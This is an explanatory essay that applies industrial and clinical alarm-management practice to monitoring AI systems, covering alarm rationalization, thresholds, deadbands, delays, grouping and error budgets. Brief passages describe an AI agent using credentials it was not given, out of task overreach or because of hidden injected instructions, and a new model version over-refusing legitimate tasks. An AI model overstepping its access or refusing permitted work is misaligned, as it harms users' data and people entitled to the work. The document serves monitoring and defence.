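A high-priority alarm would wake someone at night, a medium one would go to whoever is on duty, and a low one would go to its owner during working hours. High-priority alarms should be rare. Sands says that when a plant sets its alarm priorities correctly, a high-priority alarm is "a scary thing". A ticket is a task that someone has to do but can wait its turn, so it isn't an alarm.

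Plant alarms often have a clear deadline, such as the moment a tank will overflow. Losses from an AI model are more likely to build up gradually. A team can still use the matrix if it estimates how long the loss will take to become serious or severe.

Fixed rules are useful when severity is hard to estimate. *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*, from the engineering consultancy E2G, gives the example of assigning the highest priority to every alarm about an immediate danger to life or health. The agent service could likewise assign the highest priority to every alarm about an agent gaining access to another customer's data.

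### Where rejected signals go

Many signals that fail the review are still useful. In exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm*, Stauffer blames part of the overload in control rooms on plants that use the alarm display for everything an operator needs to know. The remedy is to send the other information somewhere else.

A log is enough if nobody needs the information now but an investigator might want it later. If the trend over several weeks matters more than any one reading, the signal belongs in a regular report that a named person has to read. A ticket suits work that can wait, or work for someone other than the operator. If harm would occur before a person could respond, the system needs to act automatically. LANL recommends removing an existing notification if it doesn't qualify as an alarm or as either of the two milder kinds of notice in its guidance.

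Plants also have names for messages that are not alarms. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) defines alerts, prompts and notices for operators and other staff. As exida explains the terms, an alert reports an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but doesn't qualify as an alarm. A prompt requires a timely response as part of normal operation, and a notice requires no timely response. If an AI agent pauses to ask a user's permission for a payment, its request is a prompt. It needs a quick answer, but nothing is wrong, so it should not appear in a list of alarms.

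### The rules in hospitals and at Google

A 2020 amendment to IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical devices, added definitions of actionable and non-actionable alarms. According to Klopfenstein and colleagues, an alarm is actionable under this definition if one would expect staff to intervene, within a time that depends on the alarm's priority, to prevent or counteract a decline in the patient's condition. An alarm without such an expected intervention is non-actionable.

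Klopfenstein and colleagues adapted this definition for their study of hospital records and counted an alarm as actionable if staff actually intervened. A team deciding which alarms to keep should use the original definition, because under the adapted one, an important alarm that everybody ignored would count as non-actionable and the team might delete it.

Google has a similar rule for its site-reliability engineers, the staff who keep its services running. Their handbook reserves pager alerts for problems that a person must act on immediately. Signals that need action later become tickets, and those that need no action go into a log. The handbook also advises against pager alerts that need only a mechanical response, since engineers can automate that response.

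The lender's drift alarm fails all three rules because the analyst can do nothing in response. The rules give different results in other cases. If a server freezes every few days and the operator always restarts it, the alarm meets ISA's definition, but Google's engineers would write a script to restart the server. Google's approach seems better, as long as the script raises an alarm when the restart fails.

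The rules also differ on faults in the monitoring equipment. Klopfenstein and colleagues don't count an alarm as actionable just because a sensor has slipped, whereas ISA's definition covers equipment malfunctions. ISA's definition is safer for AI systems, because somebody has to restart the lender's overnight drift check if it fails to run.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

These rules give yes-or-no answers, but many signals fall in between. A simple calculation helps with those. Let p be the chance that the problem is real when the alarm goes off, L the loss if nobody responds, a the share of that loss that the response averts, and c the cost of interrupting someone. On average, an alarm is worth sending when

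p × a × L > c.

This is the condition from the experiments on false alarms, with a added so that only the loss someone can prevent counts. If a is zero, the left side is zero no matter how large the loss or how certain the problem, so no threshold could make the lender's drift alarm worth sending to the analyst. It might still be worth sending to a manager, because a depends on who receives the alarm.

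The value of *a* also depends on how reliably people respond. An example risk calculation in exida's *Use Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer* uses a 20 percent chance that the operator fails to respond correctly and in time. On that assumption, *a* can be at most 0.8, even if a correct and timely response would prevent the whole loss.

The cost c includes a few minutes of someone's time, the sleep lost to a needless page, and the chance that the page slows the response to the next alarm. NIH describes an alarm as an intentional interruption and warns that operators have a limited ability to filter out irrelevant information.

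Suppose that at 2 a.m. a check finds that the lender's income column may have switched from dollars to cents, which would make every applicant look a hundred times richer. One such alarm in five is real, so p is 0.2. If nobody responds, staff will find the fault in a weekly review, after it has cost the lender $14,000 in bad loans. An engineer who gets up and fixes it has an 80 percent chance of preventing the whole loss, so a is 0.8. The lender puts the cost of waking the engineer at $200. The expected saving is

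0.2 × 0.8 × $14,000 = $2,240,

which is far more than $200, so a page is much better than doing nothing.

An alarm can pass the test and still be the wrong way to send the information. Here, a ticket is better than a page. The engineer would read it at 9 a.m., and the interruption would cost only $20. Few people apply for loans at night, so the fault would have cost just $140 by then, leaving $13,860 to save. The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.8 × $13,860, or about $2,218. Subtracting the cost of the interruption makes the ticket worth $2,198, compared with $2,040 for the page. The page would be better only if the lender stood to lose more than $1,125 between 2 a.m. and 9 a.m., because 0.2 × 0.8 × $1,125 equals the $180 difference in interruption cost.

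The same calculation shows when "investigate" is an adequate response. Suppose a vaguer signal has the same p and L, but an investigation finds the cause of a real problem in time in only one case in ten, and the fix then saves half of the loss. Then a is 0.05 and the expected saving is $140, which is enough to justify a $20 ticket but not a $200 page.

The formula gives less guidance for AI agents, because nobody knows p or L well, and a large enough L can justify almost any alarm. If an agent might cause $100 million of damage, an alarm that is right once in 100,000 times has an expected saving of $800 when a is 0.8, so it passes the test against a cost of $200. But after thousands of false alarms, responders would close the real one unread, as the experiments on crying wolf suggest, and a would fall towards zero. A team therefore has to estimate what a will be after months of such alarms.

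### Three signals from AI systems

The table shows how the lender and the agent service might fill in the record for three common signals. The facts and figures are invented.

| Entry | Input drift at the lender | More refusals after a release | Agent tries credentials it was not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Different applicants, or chance | A new version that is too cautious, or more harmful requests | An agent overstepping its task, hidden instructions, or wrong permissions |
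| Preventable consequence | Further bad loans | Further legitimate tasks refused | Access to other people's data |
| Response | Tighten lending limits | Restore the previous version | Block the attempt automatically; if that fails, cut off the agent and replace the credentials |
| Time available | Weeks | About six hours | Seconds for the block, minutes if it fails |
| Priority | None | Medium | High if the block fails |
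| Owner | Credit-risk manager | Release engineer on duty | Security engineer on call |
| Destination | Ticket | Alarm | Automatic block, with a page if it fails and a ticket if it works |

The lender's team would start by splitting the drift signal in two. A simple check for impossible values will find many broken columns without comparing populations, and a data engineer can repair a broken column within minutes. That check should have its own signal, worded differently so that nobody mistakes it for the usual morning drift message.

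The remaining possibility is that the applicants have changed. The credit-risk manager can respond by tightening the lending limits and has weeks to decide, so under the matrix this signal should be a ticket. The monitor should open one ticket and add each day's result to it. The manager might reasonably conclude that the new applicants are no riskier and leave the limits alone. The ticket would still be useful, because it reached someone who could have changed the limits.

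A refusal occurs when a model declines to do what a user wants. Suppose the agent service normally refuses 2 percent of its million daily sessions, and the rate rises to 6 percent after a new version goes live. That is 40,000 extra refusals a day, or about 1,667 an hour. If 10,000 wrongly refused tasks count as serious harm, and all the extra refusals are wrong, operators have six hours to respond. This is a medium-priority alarm under the matrix.

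If the new version is too cautious, the engineer should restore the old one. But if someone has started sending thousands of harmful requests, the refusals are correct, and restoring a more permissive version could do damage. The engineer can check which has happened by running a sample of the refused requests through both versions.

A rise in refusals is harder to act on when there is no recent release to undo. LANL's guidance recommends masking an alarm in operating modes where it isn't valid, such as masking a pump's low-flow alarm when the pump is not running. The agent service could likewise keep the refusal alarm active for a day after each release and open a ticket for a rise at any other time.

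In the third case, an agent finds a password in a file and tries to log in with it, although neither the user nor the service gave it that password. The agent may be overstepping its task to get the job done, following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, or doing legitimate work that someone forgot to authorize. A login takes seconds, far less than LANL's five minutes, so the service needs an automatic block.

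After a successful block, someone should find out how the agent got the password and replace it, but a ticket for the next working day is usually enough. If the block fails and the agent logs in with someone else's password, the security engineer should get a page at any hour. Sands gives the highest priority to similar failures of a plant's automatic protection, such as a valve that doesn't close, and describes an incident in which staff had just enough time to shut another valve.

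### Early warnings and evidence

One objection to these rules is that some signals are valuable long before anyone can act on them. Richard Slaugenhaupt makes a version of this argument about industrial plants in *Should there be fewer alarms, more alarms, or just the right number*. Modern instruments can diagnose their own faults, and Slaugenhaupt argues that engineers should often add these warnings to the alarm system because they can reveal the root cause of a wider problem.

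The example is a pressure transmitter whose electronics are starting to fail. Control-room operators will not repair it, so a simple interpretation of the rules would send the warning to maintenance. Slaugenhaupt calls this shortsighted if the transmitter's reading is critical. The transmitter may fail before anyone repairs it, and by the time other alarms go off, the operators will have lost their chance to avoid the upset. With an early warning, they could switch to a backup or compensate for the missing reading another way.

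This is a good reason to think harder about the response, but it doesn't require an exception to the rule. The operators can take an action other than the repair, so a is greater than zero. Slaugenhaupt accepts that operators must be able to fix or mitigate the problem, and wants filters that hide diagnostic warnings when they are irrelevant. A team that wants an early warning about an AI model should be able to name a similar preparation. The lender might start checking a sample of loans by hand, or make sure the previous model is ready to use. If the team only plans to keep watching, a dashboard or a weekly report is enough.

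A signal may be valuable as evidence even if nobody responds to it immediately. A record of every password an agent tried could help an investigator months later, or reveal a pattern that no single session shows. The service has to store the signal, but it can do so without interrupting anyone. Nobody might ever look at the record, so the service should name someone to review it and set a date.

The objection is strongest for unforeseen problems. A team can't write down the right response to a kind of failure it has never imagined, so under strict rationalization it might reject the only signal of that failure. This matters more for AI agents than for pumps, because an agent can go wrong in many more ways. But the response doesn't have to fit the exact cause. Stopping the agent and saving the record of its steps will limit the damage from many different failures, as long as the person who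 gets the alarm is allowed to stop the agent.

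## Setting thresholds, delays and grouping

A justified alarm can still go off far too often if its settings are poor. The team has to choose the level that triggers it, how long the condition must last, when the alarm clears, and what happens when several alarms arrive together. In plants, ISA expects teams to set the level and priority during rationalization, and leaves delays and similar settings to a later design stage. Teams monitoring AI systems need to do some extra arithmetic first, because the problems they look for can be extremely rare.

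### Why most alarms from an accurate monitor are false

Suppose that 10 of the agent service's million daily sessions contain a real problem. The misalignment monitor flags 90 percent of the sessions with real problems (its detection rate) and 0.1 percent of the harmless sessions (its false-alarm rate). Each day it therefore flags 9 of the 10 problem sessions and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only 9 of its roughly 1,009 flags are correct.

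The share of alarms that are true is called precision. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

The numerator is the share of all sessions that produce a true alarm, and the denominator is that share plus the share that produce a false alarm. With b = 0.00001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.001, precision is 0.9 percent.

A better detection rate would barely help, because even a monitor that caught all ten problems would have only 10 true flags in 1,010. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would help more, leaving about 100 false flags and raising precision to 8 percent. For half the flags to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 9 harmless sessions in a million.

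Developers can easily miss this in testing. If they try the monitor on 1,000 bad sessions and 1,000 harmless ones, it will produce about 900 true flags and one false one, so its measured precision will be about 99.9 percent. But half the sessions in the test set are bad, compared with one in 100,000 on the live service. A thousand harmless sessions are also far too few to measure the false-alarm rate, because one more false flag would double the estimate and one fewer would reduce it to zero.

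The service's real base rate is also unknown. With 1,000 real problems a day instead of 10, the same monitor would have a precision of 47 percent. A sudden rise in precision could therefore mean the agents are behaving worse.

### Adding a second check

The usual remedy is a slower, more careful check that reads only the flagged sessions. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of the true flags and 1 percent of the false ones. About 8 true and 10 false flags remain, so precision rises to 45 percent. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag, daily review time falls from 168 hours to 3. However, the two checks together detect 81 percent of real problems instead of 90, so they miss about one more problem a day.

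This calculation assumes that the second check rejects 99 percent of the first check's mistakes. It may reject far fewer if both checks make the same mistakes. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 false flags come from customers who use the agents to test their own security. Both checks flag an agent that tries one password after another as an attack, so the second check keeps all 200, plus 1 percent of the other 800. Reviewers then get 208 false flags along with the 8 true ones, and precision is below 4 percent. The service should therefore measure the second check on flags that the first one got wrong, because a random sample of harmless sessions would make the second check look better than it is.

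The second check also can't recover anything that the first one missed, because it never sees those sessions.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies a related weakness. Many companies use a language model as a judge to score their product's answers, and raise an alarm when the scores fall. But the scores also fall if the judge becomes stricter. Li's remedy is to have the current judge regularly rescore a set of test items with fixed human labels. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so if their scores change, the judge has changed.

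In one experiment, Li instructed the judge to score more strictly and left the product unchanged. With 200 labelled items and a waiting period before attributing a change to the product, the procedure correctly identified the judge as the cause in 57 of 60 runs on one dataset and all 60 on another. A smaller version, tested on an artificial shift in the judge's scores, used 50 labelled items and scored them a quarter as often. It wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, because the product alarm went off long before there was enough evidence about the judge.

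### Fifty tests a day

The lender's difficulty is the number of tests. Its monitor checks 50 features every day. Suppose each check is a statistical test at the 5 percent level, so that it raises a false alarm on 5 percent of days when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm on a given day is

1 − 0.95^50 = 92 percent.

The lender can expect 2.5 false alarms a day, or 75 a month.

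A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. The lender then tests each feature at the 0.1 percent level, and the chance of a false alarm on a given day falls to about 5 percent. The correction still works if the features are related, as income and loan size are. But it covers only one day's tests. Over a 30-day month, the lender runs 1,500 tests and should still expect 1.5 false alarms.

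The correction makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose a feature's daily average shifts by three standard errors, or three times its typical random error. An uncorrected test would detect this on 85 percent of days, and the corrected one on 39 percent. If the shift lasts, the correction lengthens the average wait for an alarm from 1.2 days to 2.6. The longer wait matters little to a lender with weeks to respond, but the lower detection rate would matter much more if the shift lasted only a day.

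### Five drift detectors compared

Singh's simulation shows how different detectors handle this trade-off, using a dataset of about 30,000 records and 14 features. Singh varied the daily batch from 50 to 500 records in steps of 50 and ran every combination five times with different random draws.

PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compare one feature at a time. KS measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least that big. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the features together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell the day's records from the reference records, and raises an alarm if the classifier does clearly better than guessing. KS, MMD and LSDD used a 5 percent significance level.

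With no drift, the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30, was:

| Detector | 50 records | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Singh then made the people in the data older, phasing the change in over ten days. With 200 records a day, the detectors raised an alarm on the following share of those days, with the average delay before the first alarm in brackets:

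| Detector | 5 years older | 10 years older | 20 years older |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 30% (7.4 days) | 68% (4.2 days) | 90% (2.0 days) |
| PSI | 40% (5.2 days) | 66% (3.6 days) | 84% (2.6 days) |
| LSDD | 8% (7.0 days) | 48% (5.8 days) | 74% (3.6 days) |
| Adversarial validation | 0% | 0% | 46% (6.4 days) |
| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each delay includes the time the drift took to grow. MMD never detected anything, although it was one of the best detectors by false alarms alone. Singh blames its default settings, which are poorly suited to a shift in a single feature. KS had the best balance, and PSI was nearly as good once it had enough data.

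The false-alarm counts for KS look too low. At the 5 percent level, one test a day should raise a false alarm on 1.5 days in 30, and 14 independent tests a day should raise at least one on about 15 days. Singh found 0.4 days at most, and does not say how the software combined 14 results into one daily alarm. The runs reported as uncorrected may already have included a correction, which would also explain why the counts were identical with and without correction. A team that runs 14 uncorrected tests should expect far more false alarms than the first table shows.

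The results for PSI are easier to use. A lender with 50 applicants a day could pool five days of them and run PSI on the 250 records, a batch size at which Singh found 0.4 false alarms in 30 checks. But up to five days would pass between a change and the next check, and the first batch after the change would still contain some applicants from before it.

### Tests for continuous monitoring

You can only apply a Bonferroni correction if you know the number of tests in advance, and most monitors have no end date. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that someone who tests a stable model every day at the 5 percent level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year. Statisticians have designed anytime-valid tests for people who look at the data continually and may stop at any moment.

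These tests work like a series of bets. Suppose a monitor tracks the size of a model's errors. If nothing has changed, each new error is equally likely to fall in the upper or lower half of the past ones. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, then multiplies it by 1.5 when an error falls in the upper half and by 0.5 when it falls in the lower half. While the model is stable, the stake stays the same on average. Ville's inequality shows that such a stake has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitor runs, so setting the alarm at 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5 percent.

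If the model gets worse, the stake grows. Eight large errors in a row would take it from 1 to 25.6. If 80 percent of the errors fell in the upper half, it would reach 20 after about 16 observations. Statisticians call the running stake an e-process.

Farran compared a monitor of this kind with seven standard detectors on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 records before a change and 2,500 after it. Farran's monitor raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8 percent of streams. Four of the standard detectors did so in more than 90 percent, though Farran left them on their default settings. Another standard detector, ADWIN, raised false alarms in only 0.9 percent. ADWIN also reacted faster. It needed 27 records after a sudden change, compared with 77 for Farran's monitor, and 115 compared with 1,919 when the change began in one small region of the data and spread. ADWIN offers no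 guarantee for an unlimited stream, but a team that has tested it on its own data might reasonably prefer it.

Li found a similar gap for tests on the judge. A common industry practice is to repeat a standard test at the 5 percent level on the latest scores whenever a new one arrives. This practice raised false alarms on 75 percent of drift-free streams in one dataset and 67 percent in the other, compared with about 3 percent for the e-process.

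Teams should check what a monitor's false-alarm guarantee covers. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) describes several monitors for a model that predicts which borrowers will pay off their mortgages early. One has at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. Another, which keeps restarting to catch new changes, guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. If the team restarts this monitor after each alarm, the guarantee allows an average of about six false alarms in ten years.

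Xu's monitors also separate two problems that need different responses. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, and the model predicts too few early repayments even if it still picks out the right borrowers. The team then needs to adjust the overall level of the predictions. If high scores no longer go with early repayment as strongly as before, the team has to review the model itself. For a model that Xu retrained every year, the level monitor was above its threshold in 69 of the 116 months from January 2016 to August 2025. The monitor for a weakened link between scores and repayments never reached its threshold. A single combined alarm would have been on for most of that period without showing which response was needed.

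The guarantees of many of these tests assume that the order of the observations carries no information while nothing has changed. Real data often break this assumption. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used one of these tests to monitor a system that corrects forecasts as it runs, on five real data streams in which one forecast's error helps to predict the next. The test fired in all 135 runs. On artificial data that met the assumption, the same code fired in at most one run in 60. They also fed the whole system artificial data with no drift, and the monitor fired in all 60 runs because the system's own corrections had made the errors depend on each other.

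The false alarms did harm because each one triggered an automatic adjustment. During one difficult stretch of weather data, the alarms repeated every five to ten steps and kept the adjustment switched on. The error then rose to 12 times what it was without the monitor. A team can avoid this by running the monitor on its own recorded data from a quiet period and counting the alarms before connecting the monitor to anything.

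Even a perfectly calibrated drift test will flag harmless changes. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests only whether the model's average loss has risen too far, so a harmless change in the inputs should not set it off. Like the other tests of a model's errors, it needs some evidence about outcomes, which the lender won't have for a year.

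### Deadbands

A statistical test checks whether a change is real. Simpler settings deal with an alarm that chatters, meaning it repeatedly turns on and off. One such setting is a deadband, a gap between the level that turns the alarm on and the level that turns it off.

ISA's *AutoQuiz* gives an example from an exam for engineers. A pressure gauge reads from 0 to 100, the normal pressure is 50, and the alarm goes on at 60. Random noise moves the reading by a little under 2 points. With a deadband of 1 point, the noise alone could make the alarm chatter, switching it off and on again. With a deadband of 10, the alarm would not clear until the pressure fell below the normal 50, so it might stay on indefinitely. The recommended deadband is 2 points, just above the noise.

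exida's *Why Should I Use an Alarm Deadband* lists starting values from EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarms. They are 5 percent for flow, 2 percent for level and pressure, and 1 percent for temperature. A team with an AI system can measure the noise itself. Suppose the agent service's refusal alarm goes on at 4 percent, and the hourly readings are 4.1, 3.9, 4.2, 3.8 and 4.1. Without a deadband, that makes three alarms in five hours. If the alarm clears only below 3.5 percent, it makes one. With about 42,000 sessions an hour, chance alone moves the rate by only about 0.1 points, so half a point is ample unless the mix of users changes a lot from hour to hour.

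A deadband costs no detection time, because the alarm still goes on at the same level. It does take longer to clear.

### Delay timers

An on-delay holds an alarm back until the condition has lasted for a set time. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial software, gives the example of an electric motor that briefly draws a large current when it starts. This surge is normal, and only a current that stays high is a problem. An off-delay keeps the alarm on for a while after the reading returns to normal, so that if the problem quickly recurs, it doesn't count as a new alarm. Dunn and Sands say that an off-delay of 5 seconds dramatically reduces chattering, and that 60 seconds turns a cluster of repeats into one alarm.

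Unlike an off-delay, an on-delay postpones every true alarm by its full length, but it can also reduce the number of alarms. Welch, Kanter and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization*, used 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients on general hospital wards to predict how many alarms different settings would produce. With the alarm threshold at 85 percent blood oxygen, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cut the predicted number of alarms per patient per day by 44 percent, from 4.8 to 2.7. Lowering the threshold to 83 percent and keeping the 20-second delay would have cut it further, to 1.9, but no alarm would have sounded for a patient whose oxygen settled at 84 percent.

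Welch and colleagues worked for the company that makes the monitors. They also did not check whether any of the suppressed alarms mattered, which is a serious gap because a delay removes short true alarms as well as short false ones.

The effect of a delay also varies by signal. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that ten more seconds of delay could remove up to 55 percent of alarms for a slow heartbeat but only 11 percent of those for low blood pressure. This is probably because a cuff measures blood pressure only every so often, so a new reading rarely arrives within the extra ten seconds. For the same reason, an hour's delay would not reduce alarms from the lender's drift check, which runs once a day.

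The time available for a response limits how long an alert can be delayed. The agent service has about six hours to deal with a rise in refusals, so that alert can wait 30 minutes. An alert for an agent that has logged in with someone else's password should fire immediately.

Delay timers can also miss a serious problem that comes and goes. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten. An alarm with a ten-minute delay never goes off, because each recovery resets the timer.

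### Several breaches in a row

For a check that runs once a day, the equivalent of an on-delay is a rule that requires several breaches in a row. If each of the lender's tests has a 5 percent chance of a false breach, and the days are independent, the chance of a false breach on all of three given days is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Across 50 features, the lender would get a false alarm roughly once every six months, instead of 75 a month.

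Requiring three breaches in a row delays detection by at least two days. If each daily test has an 85 percent chance of detecting a shift, the average wait rises from 1.2 days to 4.2. If the chance is only 50 percent, the wait rises from 2 days to 14, because every miss resets the count. Requiring any two breaches in three days cuts that 14-day wait to less than 5 days. Over three given days, the chance of a false alarm on one feature is then 0.7 percent, much higher than with three in a row but far below the 14 percent for a single-breach rule.

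*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) applies the same idea to a model that predicts whether a business process will end badly. The alarm goes off only if the predicted risk stays above the threshold for a set number of events. The paper tunes that number and the threshold together, which makes sense because a stricter threshold needs fewer repeats.

Requiring three breaches in a row barely helps when the tests are not independent. Many monitors test a rolling window, such as the last 30 days, so tomorrow's window shares 29 of its days with today's, and one freak day can cause a breach every day for a month. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) measured this effect in a simulation with 20 connections and 151 overlapping windows. Even with a strict threshold for each test, 90 percent of runs without any change produced a false alarm. Raising the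 threshold and requiring more consecutive breaches cut that to 10 percent, but the monitor then missed 18 of 40 real changes, compared with none at the loosest settings.

### One alarm for one cause

Delays and deadbands work on one alarm at a time, so they do little about a flood of alarms, such as when the lender's overnight job fails and sets off all 50 feature checks. If the monitor groups alarms by the job that supplied the data, the analyst gets one alarm that lists 50 columns and can see at once that the job is the likely cause.

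The simplest way to group alarms is by time. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) tested a phone app that listens for sounds of distress and alerts the user's friends. One volunteer's phone produced 1,197 false alarms in 13.5 hours. Merging alarms that came close together, with a 30-minute limit, reduced them to 14. Another volunteer's 304 false alarms over 57 hours fell to 20. Extending the limit to an hour made little difference.

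The remaining alarms were still false, so this kind of grouping reduces interruptions without making the detector more accurate. It can also hide a second problem. If a real emergency had begun ten minutes after a false alarm, the friends would have received no new message. Grouping by cause is safer than grouping by time alone, and a more severe alarm should always send a new message, even if it belongs to an existing group.

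A monitor can group alarms without delaying the first one if it sends that alarm immediately and adds later ones to it. Some systems instead collect the whole group before sending anything, so a five-minute collection period delays the first alarm by five minutes. Sending the first alarm immediately also helps with diagnosis, because the alarm that came first is often a good clue to the cause. *Applying alarm management* (Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2019) lists "first-out" alarming, which relies on this order, among the methods for handling alarm floods.

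They also describe a way to prevent some groups of alarms. A water system normally runs at 70°C and heats itself to 85°C every night to kill germs. A fixed alarm at 75°C would go off every night, so the control system raises the limit to 95°C during the hot phase. Similarly, if the lender's usual alarm goes off every year before Christmas, the lender could compare December's applicants with those of earlier Decembers.

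### Alarms on an error budget

Some services can tolerate a certain number of failures, and the important thing to monitor is how fast they use up that allowance. Google's engineers set a service-level objective (SLO), such as 99.9 percent of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1 percent is the error budget. If the agent service adopted that target and counted sessions that crash or time out as failures, its 30 million monthly sessions would give it a budget of 30,000 failures.

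Google calculates that an alarm set to go off whenever more than 0.1 percent of sessions fail within ten minutes could go off 144 times a day while the service still meets its target. Averaging over 36 hours instead removes most of these alarms, but after a total outage the alarm would stay on for the next 36 hours, long after engineers had fixed the problem. Requiring failures to last an hour before the alarm goes off is worse, because a total outage would use up 140 percent of the failures allowed for the month before anyone was alerted.

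Google's solution uses the burn rate, which is the failure rate divided by the rate that would use up the budget in 30 days. At a burn rate of 10, the budget lasts three days. Google recommends sending a page if the burn rate over the past hour is above 14.4. An hour at that rate uses 2 percent of the budget, which is 600 failures for the agent service. A second rule sends a page at a burn rate of 6 over six hours, and a third opens a ticket at a burn rate of 1 over three days.

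If failures start suddenly and continue at a constant rate, the average over the window climbs steadily, and the time to an alarm is

window length × burn-rate threshold × 0.1 percent / failure rate.

For the agent service, this gives:

| Failure rate | Burn rate | Result | Time to alarm or ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | Page | 52 seconds |
| 5% | 50 | Page | 17 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | Page | 3.6 hours |
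| 0.2% | 2 | Ticket | 36 hours |

Unlike a fixed timer, this delay is shorter when the failure is more severe. An engineer is alerted to a total outage within a minute, while a brief failure that uses little of the error budget triggers no alert.

Google adds a short window to each rule so that alarms stop soon after the failures do. The one-hour rule, for example, also requires a burn rate above 14.4 over the past five minutes. Once the failures stop, the five-minute burn rate falls quickly, and the alarm clears after about five minutes instead of an hour. A severe failure can trigger several rules at once, so the monitor also has to suppress duplicate alarms.

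Burn rates work poorly when there is little traffic. Google notes that at ten requests an hour, one failure is a burn rate of 1,000 and uses 13.9 percent of the month's budget. It suggests combining related services, generating artificial requests, or accepting a lower target. The lender has even less traffic, with 50 applicants a day. A budget for loan defaults would be useless for alarms because the defaults arrive a year late, but the lender could still set a budget for applications with missing or impossible values if it pooled several weeks of applications.

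An error budget also assumes that failures are interchangeable and that a few are acceptable, and neither assumption holds when an agent steals a customer's data. The ten real problems in the agent service's million daily sessions would use 1 percent of a budget that allows 1,000 failures a day, so a burn-rate alarm would never go off for them.

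## Finding why an alarm keeps firing and whether the design is at fault

Someone has to find out why an alarm keeps firing, since better settings won't silence one that stays on because something really has changed or because nobody can respond to it. Asking the questions below in order will usually locate the fault and show who has to correct it.

| Question | Fault if the answer is no | Who corrects it |
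|---|---|---|
| Is the measurement right? | Broken data or a broken check | The data engineer, or whoever maintains the check |
| Are the reference and threshold up to date? | An outdated comparison | The monitor's owner, with the model owner's agreement |
| Does the condition cause harm? | An alarm on change instead of harm | The monitor's owner |
| Does a response exist? | A system that went live without a remedy | The owner of the monitored system |
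| Does the person alarmed have the authority, information and time to respond? | An alarm that goes to the wrong person, carries too little information or comes too late | The manager who assigns duties, with the monitor's owner |

Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a team that finds the income column has switched from dollars to cents doesn't need to ask whether a rise in applicants' incomes is harmful. Faults lower in the table also tend to take longer to correct. A data engineer can often repair a column in an hour, while a bank may need months to build a way of lending without its main model. If all the answers are yes, the alarm is sound, and the team should look at the responders' workload and at how many useless alarms they have learned to discount.

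### Is the measurement right?

Teams usually work out by hand whether a drift alarm comes from a real change or from broken software. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a map of causes that would make the search more systematic. Its example is a company that predicts which customers are about to leave (churn) and sends them special offers. Data engineers maintain the pipeline that prepares the data, machine-learning engineers run the model, and business staff decide who gets an offer.

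When an alarm goes off, the team first works out which of these parts introduced the change and passes the alarm to the people who run that part. They look for a fault such as a failed job, an old table or a change in the code. If they find nothing, the team looks for an explanation outside the company, such as a holiday.

The method checks whether changes in a quantity's direct causes explain a change in the quantity itself. Suppose customers become less active. If they are also younger than before, but people of each age are as active as they used to be, then the change in age explains the fall: P(age) has changed and P(activity | age) has not. If the ages are the same as before, P(activity | age) must have changed, perhaps because of a logging fault or an unmeasured influence.

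The lender can use the same reasoning when incomes jump. If more applications now come from a wealthy region, and incomes within each region are steady, the applicants really are richer. If incomes have risen a hundredfold in every region, a data engineer should look for a change of units.

The proposal requires detailed records of the data at every stage, which many companies don't keep, and testing was left to later work. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on real datasets with simulated faults. They reproduced the observed changes on older data with known labels, then estimated how well the model was performing and how much a repair would help. Both estimates were generally better when the method treated changes in the population separately from faults in the pipeline.

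This could help the lender, which has years of old loans with known outcomes. But those loans only show how people used to repay, so they can't reveal that applicants with the same income now default more often.

### Is the reference out of date?

Suppose the lender launches a phone app, and the share of applicants under 30 rises from 20 percent to 50 percent and stays there. The model scores younger applicants as accurately as older ones, so the change does no harm. The monitor pools enough applicants to avoid the false alarms that Singh found with small batches. With two age groups, PSI is

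(0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5 / 0.2) + (0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5 / 0.8) = 0.42,

which is twice the usual limit of 0.2. Apart from random variation, the result will be the same next month and in three years, so one harmless change has set off an alarm that will never clear.

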